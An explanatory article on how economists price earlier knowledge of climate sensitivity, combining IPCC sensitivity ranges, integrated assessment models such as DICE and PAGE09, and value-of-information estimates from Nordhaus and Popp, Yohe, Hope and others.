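# What It Would Be Worth to Know the Climate's Sensitivity Sooner: The Dollar Estimates and What Drives Them

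## Climate sensitivity and how information is given a price

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth eventually warms when carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published the first estimate in 1896. Climate scientists still cannot rule out a value as low as two degrees or as high as five. The higher figure would justify much faster and more expensive cuts in emissions than the lower one, so economists have asked what it would be worth to learn the answer sooner. Their estimates range from a few billion dollars for each year sooner to tens of trillions of dollars in total. These estimates rely on some climate science, a family of computer models that link the climate to the economy, and one formula from decision theory.

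### Two measures of warming, and how well scientists know them

The standard measure is equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual global warming, in °C, from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide above its pre-industrial level. Reaching equilibrium takes a very long time because the deep ocean keeps warming for centuries after the air does. The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming reached after carbon dioxide has risen 1% a year for 70 years, by which time its concentration has doubled. TCR is closer to what people now alive will experience. It is lower than ECS because the deep ocean needs more than 70 years to reach equilibrium, as *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) explains.

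The reference ranges come from the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Its chapter *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) gives a best estimate of 3°C for ECS, with a likely range (at least 66% probability) of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range (at least 90%) of 2 to 5°C. For TCR, the best estimate is 1.8°C, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C and a very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4°C. The chapter assigns only medium confidence to the 5°C limit because the evidence does not exclude higher values.

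Estimates of climate sensitivity have narrowed slowly. *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* (Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2018) traces a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C back to a 1979 report. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, so new evidence can widen a range as well as narrow it.

*Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt since 2021 to narrow the range further. New reconstructions of the Pliocene, a warm epoch about three million years ago with carbon dioxide near today's level, were about a degree warmer than older ones, which seemed to imply an ECS close to 5°C. Cooper and colleagues fed the reconstructed ocean temperatures into five models of the atmosphere. They found that smaller ice sheets and different vegetation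 and topography had warmed the oceans in a pattern that reduced low cloud, which amplified the warming. Carbon dioxide alone does not produce that pattern. After correcting for it, making a similar correction for the last ice age, and combining the result with other evidence, they estimated an ECS of 2.8°C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.4°C and a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0°C. The upper limit still depends on a statistical choice. Starting from the assumption that every sensitivity between 0 and 20°C is equally probable changes the 90% range to 2.3 to 4.6°C.

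Satellite data suggest a somewhat higher ECS. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity*, compared 30 climate models with the measured gap between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, and the models with an ECS of 3 to 5°C matched it best. This test uses only one observed quantity, so it probably deserves less weight than a synthesis of several kinds of evidence, but it is a reason not to treat 4°C as a ceiling yet. The IPCC's likely range remains the usual reference, and a paper from August 2026, *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback*, still opens with it. Estimates of TCR have changed little. Boardman and colleagues, using temperatures up to 2024, estimate 1.81°C, with a very likely range of 1.28 to 2.33°C.

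Clouds are the main reason the range stays wide. Low clouds cool the surface by reflecting sunlight, while high clouds warm it by trapping heat. Allan, Arias and colleagues explain in *Frequently Asked Questions* that warming alters the height, amount and composition of clouds all at once. These changes happen on scales far too small for global climate models to represent explicitly, so the models have disagreed about their combined effect.

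Uncertainty about clouds has a large effect on ECS, as a calculation with the IPCC's numbers shows. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.93 watts per square metre to the energy the planet retains. ECS is that figure divided by the extra energy the planet sheds for each degree of warming, so an ECS of 3°C means the planet sheds about 1.31 watts per square metre per degree. The very likely range for the cloud effect extends about 0.52 watts per square metre per degree either side of its central value. If clouds alone are at the unfavourable end of that range, the planet sheds only 0.79 and ECS is 5.0°C; at the favourable end, it sheds 1.83 and ECS is 2.1°C. High values are hard to exclude because the same error can raise ECS by 2°C but lower it by less than 1°C.

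### What an integrated assessment model computes

To turn degrees into dollars, economists use integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, emissions, warming, damages and the cost of cutting emissions. The best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus first published in 1992. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, sets out the equations of its 2016 version. In each five-year period the program goes through these steps:

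1. It calculates the world's gross output from capital, population and productivity.
2. It multiplies output by the carbon emitted per dollar, subtracts the share of emissions that policy cuts, and adds emissions from land use.
3. It distributes the carbon among the atmosphere, the upper ocean and the deep ocean, and works out the warming from the amount left in the air. ECS enters here, as a single number.
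4. It applies a damage function, a formula that turns a level of warming into lost economic output. The formula is roughly quadratic, so that twice the warming does up to four times the damage.
5. It subtracts the abatement cost, the cost of cutting emissions, which rises faster than in proportion to the share cut.
6. It divides what is left between consumption now and investment in the next period's capital.

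The program then adds up people's welfare from consumption over all periods, giving later periods less weight, and searches for the path of emission cuts and saving with the highest total. The same calculation gives the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Several governments use this figure in judging regulations.

Economists disagree about how far to trust the resulting numbers. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, reports Robert Pindyck's view that such models are crucially flawed, and Geoffrey Heal's milder view that they help people understand how a complex system behaves but are too inaccurate for quantitative conclusions. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defend the models on practical grounds, arguing that officials who must weigh a regulation need some figure for the cost of carbon,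 and that a credible figure requires a model. The dispute also applies to any price these models put on climate information, since that price is the difference between two of their outputs.

### Present value

Most of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today lies decades ahead, while the cost of avoiding it falls now. Economists make the two comparable with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they scale future gains and losses down to present value. At a rate r, a loss of X dollars in t years has a present value of X/(1 + r)^t. A loss of $1 trillion in 30 years therefore counts today as $480 billion at a rate of 2.5%, $410 billion at 3% and $230 billion at 5%. A United States government working group used these three rates to estimate the social cost of carbon. The results diverge much further over longer periods. The same loss a century away counts as about $85 billion,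 $52 billion or $8 billion, so the lowest rate gives it about eleven times the weight that the highest rate does.

Economists usually set the discount rate with Ramsey's rule, r = ρ + ηg, where ρ is the discount on people's welfare merely because they live later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Nordhaus's choices of 1.5% for ρ and 1.45 for η lead to a rate of about 3.1%. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, argued for a ρ of only 0.1% on ethical grounds, and measuring the climate cannot settle that disagreement.

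Wagner and Zeckhauser note that the higher ECS is, the longer temperatures take to reach equilibrium. Part of the extra damage in the worst cases therefore arrives so late that a high discount rate removes most of its weight.

### The value of information

Suppose that a government must choose how far to cut emissions before it knows ECS. The value of information is the expected loss of the best choice made in ignorance minus the expected loss when the choice follows the news. Write L(a, S) for the loss when the government chooses a and the truth turns out to be S, and E for an average over everything S might be. Then

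value of information = min over a of E[L(a, S)] − E[min over a of L(a, S)].

In the left-hand term the government chooses one policy without knowing the climate sensitivity, while in the right-hand term it learns the sensitivity first and can choose a different policy for each value. The difference cannot be negative, because a government that learns the sensitivity can still choose the policy it would have chosen without knowing it. The difference is zero if nothing the government could learn about the sensitivity would change its choice.

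An invented example makes this concrete; none of its numbers describes the real climate. Let the loss, in trillions of dollars, be

L = S(1 − a) + 50a².

Here a is the share of emissions cut, and S is the climate damage if nobody cuts anything. Cutting a given share of emissions avoids the same share of the damage. The cuts cost 50a², so cutting half of all emissions costs 12.5 and cutting all of them costs 50. S is either 20 or 60, with equal odds. This threefold gap is plausible, since it corresponds to an ECS of 2.3°C in one case and 4°C in the other if damage grows with the square of warming.

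Without knowing S, the government can only use its average, which is 40. The expected loss is then 40(1 − a) + 50a², which is smallest when another small cut costs as much as it saves, or 100a = 40. So a = 0.4 and the expected loss is 32. If the government knows S, the same reasoning gives a = 0.2 when S is 20 and a = 0.6 when S is 60.

| Policy | Loss if S = 20 | Loss if S = 60 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
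| In ignorance: a = 0.4 either way | 20 | 44 | 32 |
| With knowledge: a = 0.2 or 0.6 | 18 | 42 | 30 |

Learning S is therefore worth $2 trillion. That is large compared with research budgets but small compared with the $32 trillion at stake, because the government's compromise of 0.4 was not a bad policy under either value of S. The same information would be worth much more to a government that would do nothing without it, or to one that faces larger damages.

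Now suppose the legislature will not allow cuts above 0.2. The government chooses 0.2 whether it doesn't know S, knows S is 20, or knows S is 60, though in the last case it would prefer 0.6. Its loss is 18 in the mild case and 50 in the severe one. Although the uncertainty is large, learning S is worth nothing because the government would choose the same cut anyway.

The value of information is different from the cost of uncertainty itself. Wagner and Zeckhauser point out that even odds of 2°C and 4°C of warming are far worse than a certain 3°C, because damage rises more steeply as warming increases. If damage is quadratic, the expected damage is about 11% higher. Research does not remove that cost, since learning that the climate is very sensitive does not make it less so, but it can let people match policy to the truth. In the invented example, the loss for any fixed a is a linear function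 of S, so uncertainty about S adds nothing to the expected loss, yet information is still worth 2.

*Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2023) helps show how much learning the true climate parameters would change the choices of the idealised planner in DICE. Smith and colleagues gave DICE a better climate component and solved it for 1,001 sets of climate parameters, all consistent with past observations and with the IPCC's ranges. At Nordhaus's discount rate of about 3.1%, the best level of carbon dioxide emissions in the middle 90% of cases fell between 39 and 49 billion tonnes in 2050, and between 5 and 41 billion in 2100. A planner with those preferences who learned the truth would therefore change mid-century plans only modestly, but later plans a great deal. When Smith and colleagues lowered the discount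 rate to about 1.4%, in a scenario that also assumed lower emissions of other gases, the 2050 range widened to between 2 and 24 billion tonnes. ECS was responsible for only part of this spread. The cooling effect of aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight, correlated with the best emissions path about as strongly as ECS did, so a planner who learned only ECS would still be uncertain about the best path.

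In each of those runs, the planner already knows the climate's parameters, so the runs illustrate only the right-hand term of the formula. The left-hand term needs a single policy chosen against the whole range of possibilities. Cai warns that using the average of the informed policies instead can give very biased answers. Averaging works in the invented example, where the average of 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.4, only because the loss there has such a simple form.

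### The general form

The example has a general solution that shows what the value depends on. Replace 50 by c/2, so that c = 100 measures how steeply the cost of cutting rises. Rearranging the loss gives

L = S − S²/(2c) + (c/2)(a − S/c)².

No policy can alter S − S²/(2c), which is the loss under the best possible response. The remaining term is the penalty for missing the ideal cut, S/c, and it grows with the square of the miss. A government that knows S pays no penalty. A government in ignorance sets a at the average of S divided by c, so it misses by the distance between S and its average, again divided by c. Square that miss, take the mean, multiply by c/2, and the result is

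value of perfect information = variance of S / (2c).

S lies 20 away from its average in both cases, so its variance is 400, and 400/200 = 2, as before. Doubling the spread of S would quadruple the value. A higher c lowers the value, because if cuts quickly become expensive, the government will not change them much whatever it learns. The average of S does not affect the value, so in this set-up research on a very large problem can be worth little if everyone already agrees on the problem's size.

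### Partial information, and information that comes late

The value of 2 is for perfect information, which means learning the true value of an uncertain quantity exactly. Real research provides partial information, which only narrows the range. Economists usually represent this as Bayesian learning, in which each new observation revises the odds on every possible value. The value of partial information depends on how much it reduces the variance on average. Information that halves the standard deviation of S from 20 to 10 reduces the variance from 400 to 100, so its value is (400 − 100)/200 = 1.5, three quarters of the value of perfect information.

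A study that identifies the true S about 93% of the time would have exactly this effect. If it pointed to 60, the government would revise its estimate of S from 40 to about 57 and cut 0.57; if it pointed to 20, the government would revise its estimate to about 23 and cut 0.23. The gain comes entirely from this change in the best estimate. The variance of the two revised estimates is 300, and 300/(2c) is again 1.5. A finding that left the estimate at 40 and only made the government surer of it would leave a at 0.4 and, in this example, save nothing. So a narrower published range does not by itself show how much the research was worth. The value of research is the average gain over all the results it might produce, calculated before the result is known.

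The value of research also depends on timing. Warming will gradually reveal ECS even if research stands still, so research mostly brings the date forward, and its value is the difference between learning now and learning later. Suppose that learning S 30 years late postpones the gain of $2 trillion by 30 years. At a 3% discount rate, the postponed gain is worth 0.41 × 2, or $0.82 trillion today, so having the knowledge now is worth $1.18 trillion more. A delay of one year reduces the value by about $58 billion. In this invented problem, learning S now rather than never is therefore worth more than thirty times as much as learning it now rather than a year from now.

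The $58 billion assumes simple postponement, which is probably not quite right for the climate, and it could be too low or too high. Carbon dioxide emitted while a government waits keeps warming the planet, and some of the consequences, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, cannot be undone for millennia. A government that learns late has therefore lost some of its options, which makes early knowledge more valuable than the $58 billion suggests. But if the best policies for a mild and a severe climate hardly differ for the next few decades, as in the higher-discount runs of Smith and colleagues, a government loses little by learning a year later. Raising the discount rate to 5% increases the one-year figure to $95 billion if the $2 trillion stays the same, but in a full model the $2 trillion would change too, because a higher rate also shrinks the distant damages that make the knowledge worth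 having.

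## Estimates that assume the truth is learned exactly: Nordhaus and the early models

The first economists to put a price on early knowledge of the climate made the same comparison as the invented example, but with full climate-economy models instead of two values of S. They assumed that a planner for the whole world learns the truth exactly on some date, and compared the outcome with that of a planner who learns it later or never. In the best-known estimate, *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?* (Nordhaus and Popp, 1997) put the value of knowledge at $1 to 2 billion for each year sooner it arrives. Nordhaus and Popp attributed three quarters of that value to two economic questions, which leaves a modest share for climate sensitivity.

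### Solving the model twice

Nordhaus and Popp used PRICE, a probabilistic extension of DICE. Khabbazan (2022), in *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered*, rebuilt PRICE on the 2016 version of DICE and made ECS its only uncertain quantity, so the mechanics are easy to follow there:

1. Khabbazan picks 20 values of ECS between 1.01 and 7.15°C, gives each a probability of 5%, and sets up a copy of the world economy for each value.
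2. Without learning, the program must choose one path of emissions for all 20 copies. The same emissions cause more warming and more damage in the copies with a high ECS. The program searches for the path that gives the highest average welfare across the copies over 300 years.
3. With learning in 2040, for example, the copies must share a path only until 2040. After that, each copy follows the path that suits its own ECS.
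4. The value of information is the average welfare with learning minus the average welfare without it.

*The value of information about solar geoengineering* (Harding, Belaia and Keith, 2022) estimates the dollar value of learning by comparing the present value of the world's expected consumption with and without it.

In such a model, the modeller sets the date of the discovery instead of simulating the research behind it, and the discovery is always complete and correct. Harding and colleagues therefore treat their figures for perfect information as an upper limit on what a planner should pay. The calculation can rank uncertainties by how much resolving them would help, but it cannot show which satellites or field studies would resolve them, or whether any could.

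### Learn then act, or act then learn

Many papers in this tradition compare two scenarios. Under "learn then act", the planner knows the truth from the start and sets policy accordingly. Under "act then learn", the planner sets policy without knowing the truth, learns it at a fixed later date (say, 2020), and then adjusts the policy. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) defines the expected value of perfect information as the difference in expected total cost between the two, which is the value of knowing the truth now rather than at the later date.

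Ha-Duong credits Alan Manne and Richard Richels with bringing sequential decisions into climate models in 1992. The planner in their model, GLOBAL 2100, did not know how strict a limit on emissions would be needed. The limit could be one of two cuts from the 1990 level, with probabilities of 16% and 24%, or there could be no limit, with a probability of 60%. Manne and Richels computed the best hedge, meaning the best policy to follow until the required limit is known. Ha-Duong objects that this does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. The average of the three targets is itself a cut, so a planner who knew that the average target would apply might also have started cutting early, and Manne and Richels did not run that case. Mori and Shiogama (2018) still use the same scheme in *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty*.

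The prospect of learning more can justify either stronger or weaker early emission cuts. The lasting effects of carbon dioxide favour cutting early in case the news is bad, but investments in cutting emissions are also hard to undo, which favours waiting in case the news is good. Ha-Duong's survey of the results up to 1998 found no agreement on which effect is larger. Nordhaus had found that uncertainty raised the best emission cuts by about 50%, while Charles Kolstad had found that the irreversibility of investment mattered more. Peck and Teisberg's result in *Global Warming Uncertainties and the Value of Information* (1993) lay between these two. In their model, the best emissions over the next 20 to 40 years were roughly the same however the uncertainty was resolved. If so, a planner already following the best policy loses little by learning late.

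### A billion or two a year

Nordhaus and Popp estimated the value of information in five ways, for all the uncertain parameters together and for each one separately. They put it at $1 to 2 billion for each year sooner that the uncertainty is resolved. The working-paper version, *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?* (1996), had put the low end at $1.5 billion. If the yearly value stays the same over a decade, learning everything ten years sooner would be worth $10 to 20 billion.

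That is the value of learning about every uncertain parameter in the model. Nordhaus and Popp found that the two most important were climate damages and the cost of cutting emissions, and that resolving them would contribute 75% of the value. The remaining quarter, $250 million to $500 million per year of earlier knowledge, covers ECS and all the other uncertain parameters. This split is only a rough guide to the value of learning ECS alone, because the values of learning two things separately need not add up to the value of learning both.

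### Why climate sensitivity ranked low

The low ranking is surprising at first, because ECS strongly influences what these models project. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) reports that climate sensitivity was the most important uncertain input to DICE's results when nobody controls emissions, and that this held across the probability distributions considered.

But information has value only if it changes the best decision, and a parameter can dominate a forecast without having much effect on that decision. Yohe (1996), in *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change*, published enough detail to show how this works. In Yohe's model, a planner sets a carbon tax. In the normal case, ECS is 2.5°C and a warming of 3°C costs 1.6% of world output. There is a 5% chance that ECS is instead 4.8°C, and a 5% chance that the damage is instead 12.48% of output.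 Yohe took these extremes from surveys of experts. The planner learns the truth in either 1995 or 2020.

The results below are for Yohe's median emissions path. Amounts are in 1990 dollars, and taxes are per tonne of carbon in 2020. If the planner knew the normal case was true, the best tax would be $8.07.

| Possible extreme, and its probability | Best tax if the planner knows the extreme is true | Hedging tax in ignorance | Value of learning in 1995 instead of 2020 |
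|---|---|---|---|
| High ECS, 5% | $15.67 | $9.02 | $0.7 billion |
| High damages, 5% | $60.15 | $18.49 | $19.7 billion |
| Both, if independent, 0.25% | $120.73 | $13.71 | $5.29 billion |
| Both, if perfectly correlated, 5% | $120.73 | $24.98 | $91.3 billion |

Learning about damages is worth 28 times as much as learning about ECS, although Yohe gave the two extremes the same probability. On the other six emissions paths, the ratio ranges from about 24 to 33.

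The formula from the invented example, variance of S/(2c), accounts for most of this gap. An ECS of 4.8°C is 1.92 times the normal value, so with quadratic damages it eventually makes the damage 3.7 times as large. But the oceans delay much of that warming. On Yohe's median path without controls, warming between 1990 and 2100 is 3.51°C with the high ECS and 2.28°C in the normal case, so the damage in 2100 is only 2.37 times as large. The high-damage case makes it 7.8 times as large immediately. When two extremes are equally probable, the variance each one creates grows with the square of its distance from the normal case. Those distances are 1.37 for the high ECS and 6.8 for high damage, and the ratio of their squares is about 25, close to Yohe's 28.

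ECS ranks low here because the experts were proportionally much less uncertain about it than about damages, and because its effects arrive later. It would rank higher if a survey found a narrower spread for damages, or if the discount rate were lower.

The two uncertainties also interact, because by the same formula the value of learning ECS grows with the square of the damage done at each level of warming. If the planner already knew that damages were 7.8 times the normal figure, learning ECS would be worth about 60 times as much, or around $40 billion instead of $0.7 billion. This extrapolates a simple formula a long way, but the direction is probably right, so research on damages can make research on climate sensitivity more valuable. The last row of the table shows the extreme case of perfect correlation, in which a planner who learned ECS would also learn the damages, so the whole $91.3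 billion would count as the value of learning ECS. Yohe doubted that such a correlation is realistic, since it is hard to explain why a sensitive climate would also make each degree of warming more harmful.

Yohe's results fit those of Nordhaus and Popp reasonably well. Learning about damages 25 years earlier is worth $19.7 billion, or about $0.8 billion per year, and learning about ECS is worth about $28 million per year. The two studies are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Yohe's model uses the damage function from DICE, and Nordhaus and Manne circulated the memo that defined the extreme cases.

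The value also depends on the cost of cutting emissions, which enters the formula through c. One of Yohe's paths has lower emissions in 2100 than the median path (15.6 billion tonnes of carbon against 20.2 billion), but it assumes the economy can switch away from fossil fuels more easily. Learning about damages is worth $48.55 billion on that path, more than twice as much as on the median one.

Not all studies produce the same ranking. Peck and Teisberg, using a model called CETA (Carbon Emissions Trajectory Assessment), found that resolving the costs of warming was nearly as important as resolving its extent. Newbold and Marten (2014), in *The value of information for integrated assessment models of climate change*, compared ECS with two parts of the damage function, damages at low and at high temperatures. They estimated what share of consumption a planner would give up for a new study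 before setting a carbon tax, varying the study's precision. Damages at high temperatures ranked first in their central results. This seems plausible, since most empirical studies of damages stop at about 3°C of warming, and the case for drastic policy depends heavily on what happens beyond that.

In these studies, knowing the economic damages is usually worth more than knowing ECS, but the order depends on how wide a range the modeller gives each quantity, and Peck and Teisberg's result shows that it can reverse. A quantity that is worth more to know is not necessarily a better research target. Damages at 5°C may be worth more to know than ECS but much harder to learn, since no modern economy has experienced that much warming.

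### Later runs for climate sensitivity alone

Khabbazan's version of PRICE isolates the value of learning ECS. Compared with never learning it, learning ECS in 2020 is worth about 0.1% of welfare in a baseline without policy, and learning it in 2060 is worth about 0.08%. A 40-year delay loses only about a fifth of the value. If the delay postponed the whole gain, Nordhaus's 1.5% annual discount on later welfare would remove about 45% of it. Most of the gain evidently comes from decisions after 2060, which a planner who learns ECS in 2060 can still make well.

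Khabbazan also replaced the damage function with a penalty for warming beyond 2°C, which is closer to how governments state their goals. When the penalty was set the usual way, the value of learning ECS rose to between 1.2% and 1.6% of baseline welfare. With a revised method that lets the weight on the penalty change over time, learning ECS in 2020 was worth almost nothing, and learning it in 2060 was worth 0.07%. Learning was worth so little in the revised version because carbon prices hardly changed after the planner learned the truth. The physical uncertainty was the same in all these runs.

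Harding and colleagues estimated that learning ECS exactly in 2020 was worth about $18 trillion. They used an extended version of DICE with five possible values of ECS and a 3% discount rate, and counted consumption from 2020 to 2200. Their estimate is roughly ten thousand times Nordhaus and Popp's yearly figure, but the two measure different things because Harding and colleagues compared learning at once with never learning.

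The $18 trillion estimate is for a world without solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. When Harding and colleagues included it, the value of learning ECS fell to about $6 trillion, because solar geoengineering acts quickly and a planner who discovers late that the climate is very sensitive can still limit the damage. They note that the value would rise again if solar geoengineering turned out not to work. They estimate that learning how well it works is worth about $9.3 trillion, comparable with the value of learning ECS.

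### What the planner would have done anyway

A much smaller problem shows why information is worth less when a response is readily available. Yohe (1991), in *Uncertainty, climate change and the economic value of information*, studied how to protect Long Beach Island, a built-up barrier island in New Jersey, from rising seas. One option was a $285 million dike, which the island would need once the sea had risen by 43 cm. Depending on the scenario, that would happen between 2015 and 2069. Yohe calculated the expected net benefit of preparing for each date, at a discount rate of 3%. The example is only illustrative because the figures leave out the loss of the beachfront, which a dike would ruin.

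With no further information, the best plan was to be ready by 2015, the earliest date. Its expected benefit was $188.1 million. Knowing the right date in advance would raise this to $191.8 million, so perfect information was worth only $3.7 million. Preparing early costs little in this example and protects against a fast rise, because if the sea rises slowly the authorities can set the plan aside and build later. Thirty years of watching the sea rise would give them an imperfect idea of the right date, worth about $0.4 million.

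Perfect information about the same sea-level scenarios is worth much more to authorities who plan badly. If they prepare for the middle scenario, in which the sea reaches the threshold in 2039, their expected benefit is only $115.0 million, because in the faster scenarios the sea reaches the threshold before the dike is finished. Perfect information is worth $76.8 million to them, about 20 times as much as it is worth to authorities who hedge well.

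Peck and Teisberg found the same effect on a global scale. In their model, if the world follows the best policy under uncertainty, eventually resolving the uncertainty is worth a lot relative to the research budgets of the time, but resolving it immediately is worth little more than resolving it within about twenty years. They concluded that there was time to plan a research programme carefully. *Uncertainty and the value of information with stochastic losses from global warming* (1996) later used a related model, CETA-R, which treats climate change as a risk of large sudden losses. In that analysis, the value of an immediate answer rises sharply the longer the answer would otherwise take, so waiting twenty years may be acceptable even if waiting fifty is not.

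Peck and Teisberg then dropped the assumption that policy would be optimal in the meantime. If real politics would produce a poor policy under uncertainty, and an early answer would prevent it, the benefit of that answer could be up to a thousand times greater. This factor matters far more than the differences between the rankings of damages and ECS. It also depends on the assumption that governments that had not hedged against a danger would act once scientists had measured it. The planner in an optimising model always acts on what it learns, so these models provide no evidence about whether governments would.

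## Estimates that assume a stated narrowing by a stated date: Hope's PAGE results

Research rarely settles a quantity exactly, so it helps to know what narrowing the uncertainty would be worth. In *The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response* (2015), Chris Hope of Cambridge Judge Business School estimated that roughly halving the uncertainty range for the transient climate response (TCR) is worth $10.3 trillion, in 2005 dollars, if it happens in time for emissions to change in 2020. If it happens in time for 2030, it is worth $9.7 trillion, a loss of about $60 billion for each year of delay.

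### How PAGE09 differs from DICE

Hope used PAGE09, a version of his Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect model. Stern's review of climate economics used numbers from an earlier version. Like DICE, PAGE09 weighs the damage from warming against the cost of cutting emissions. It also includes the cost of adapting to a warmer climate, and it covers eight world regions and ten time periods (Hope 2011, *The PAGE09 Integrated Assessment Model*).

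DICE in its standard form uses one number for each input. PAGE09 has a range for each uncertain input, and each run draws one value from every range. One run may combine rapid warming with mild damages and expensive emission cuts, and another slow warming with severe damages. The result is the average of many thousands of runs, as Carbon Brief's *Reconciling the science, economics and policy of climate sensitivity* (2013) explains. When Hope narrows the range for TCR, he leaves the other ranges unchanged, so the planner learns about the climate but remains unsure about damages and costs.

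PAGE09 also includes a discontinuity, a large loss that becomes possible once warming passes a threshold and more likely with each further degree. This can make TCR more valuable to know. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of the loss rises by 20 percentage points for each degree above 3°C, and that the loss is 15% of world output. Avoiding a tenth of a degree then saves an expected 0.3% of output if the world is heading for 4°C, but nothing if it is heading for 2.5°C. The same emissions could lead to either, depending on TCR. With a smooth quadratic damage function like the one in DICE, avoiding a tenth of a degree is worth only 60% more at 4°C than at 2.5°C.

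Hope chose TCR because he considers it the physical quantity that contributes most to uncertainty about the impacts. Alexander Otto, Myles Allen and colleagues had found some support for this in 2013. According to Carbon Brief, their estimate of the social cost of carbon was 30% less uncertain when they based it on TCR instead of ECS. But Otto said this holds only if damage rises gradually. If there is a threshold, ECS matters more, because it determines whether the world will eventually cross it.

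PAGE09 has such a threshold, but the conflict is smaller than it looks because the model calculates ECS from TCR and a response time. If temperature approaches equilibrium with a response time of F years, then

TCR = ECS × [1 − (F/70)(1 − e^(−70/F))].

With F at about 31 years, the bracket equals 0.6, which matches the ratio of the IPCC's best estimates, 1.8°C for TCR and 3°C for ECS. Narrowing the range for TCR therefore narrows the range for ECS too, although uncertainty about F remains.

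### How Hope priced the narrowing

Hope had already used an older version of the model to search for the best emissions path under uncertainty. Hope (2008), in *Optimal carbon emissions and the social cost of carbon over time*, looked for the path with the lowest average sum of damages and abatement costs. On that path, emissions were 34% above their 2000 level in 2020, fell below it around 2050, and were 88% below it in 2100. The 2015 study adds a change in what the planner knows:

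1. With TCR anywhere in its full range, find the emissions path with the lowest average cost.
2. Choose a date, and narrow the range by about half in time for that date. The narrower range may lie towards the low end of the old one or towards the high end.
3. For each possible result, find the best emissions path again.
4. Average the costs over all the possible results. The value of the information is the amount by which this average is lower than the cost in step 1.

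The full range for TCR is 1 to 2.8°C, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015).

A rough calculation shows how a narrower range could be worth trillions of dollars. In 2013 Hope reported that lowering TCR from 1.8 to 1.4°C reduces PAGE09's social cost of carbon from about $100 to about $80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or by $5 for each tenth of a degree. The calculation assumes that every TCR value from 1 to 2.8°C is equally likely, that this slope holds across that whole range, and that research shows only which half of the range contains the true value.

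| What the planner knows | Average TCR | Social cost of carbon, per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| TCR is between 1 and 2.8°C | 1.9°C | $105 |
| TCR is in the lower half | 1.45°C | $82.50 |
| TCR is in the upper half | 2.35°C | $127.50 |

Without the research, the planner sets a carbon price of $105, which is $22.50 too high or too low. If each extra $10 on the price cuts emissions by a billion tonnes a year, about 2.5% of the world total, the planner cuts 2.25 billion tonnes a year too much or too little. The loss on each of those tonnes ranges from zero to $22.50 and averages $11.25, so the total loss is about $25 billion a year. This is the earlier formula, variance/(2c), applied to the price of a tonne.

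If the loss stays at $25 billion a year for a century, its present value at a 3% discount rate is $0.8 trillion. If the error in the carbon price grows by 2% a year, because a richer world has more to lose, the present value is $4.4 trillion. Hope's figure of $10.3 trillion is more than twice as large, perhaps because of the discontinuity, a lower discount rate, or both. An initial error of $34 instead of $22.50 would also be enough to account for the difference.

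In the version with growing errors, the first ten years contribute about 6% of the total, which also fits Hope's result that the planner loses about 6% by learning in time for 2030 instead of 2020. With constant errors, they would contribute 27%. Most of the $10.3 trillion therefore probably comes from decisions later in the century, as in Khabbazan's runs for ECS.

The estimate depends heavily on how much damage the model assigns to each tonne. In Hope's 2008 study, the social cost of carbon under business-as-usual emissions averaged $14 per tonne of carbon, or about $4 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The PAGE09 figure of $100 is about 26 times as high. The loss from a wrong carbon price grows with the square of the error, so if the error shrank in proportion to the price, the same narrowing would be worth only about $15 billion at the 2008 price. This is a crude extrapolation, and the two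 studies may differ in discounting as well as in damages. Still, it suggests that the estimate reaches trillions of dollars at least as much because of the economics in PAGE09 as because of the uncertainty about TCR.

Some of the narrowing that Hope valued may already have happened. The IPCC's 2021 very likely range for TCR, 1.2 to 2.4°C, is a third narrower than Hope's. If the two ranges were comparable, the variance would have fallen by 56%, compared with 75% if the range were halved, and about three quarters of the value of halving it would already be available. That estimate is probably too high, because the IPCC's range leaves out up to a tenth of the probability, while Hope's may leave out less.

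### The condition that emissions change

Hope says governments gain the $10 trillion only if they re-optimise emissions when the information arrives, but adjusting partway still brings some of the gain. In the invented example, a government that moves only halfway to the best cut, to 0.3 or 0.5, gains $1.5 trillion of the possible $2 trillion, because halving the distance from the best cut reduces the loss to a quarter. A government that moves a tenth of the way gains $0.38 trillion.

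According to Cambridge Judge Business School, Hope also argues that better information may be valuable even if people and governments do not act optimally under great uncertainty. The results of Yohe and of Peck and Teisberg for badly planned policy support this, but only if governments act on what they learn, which real governments may not do.

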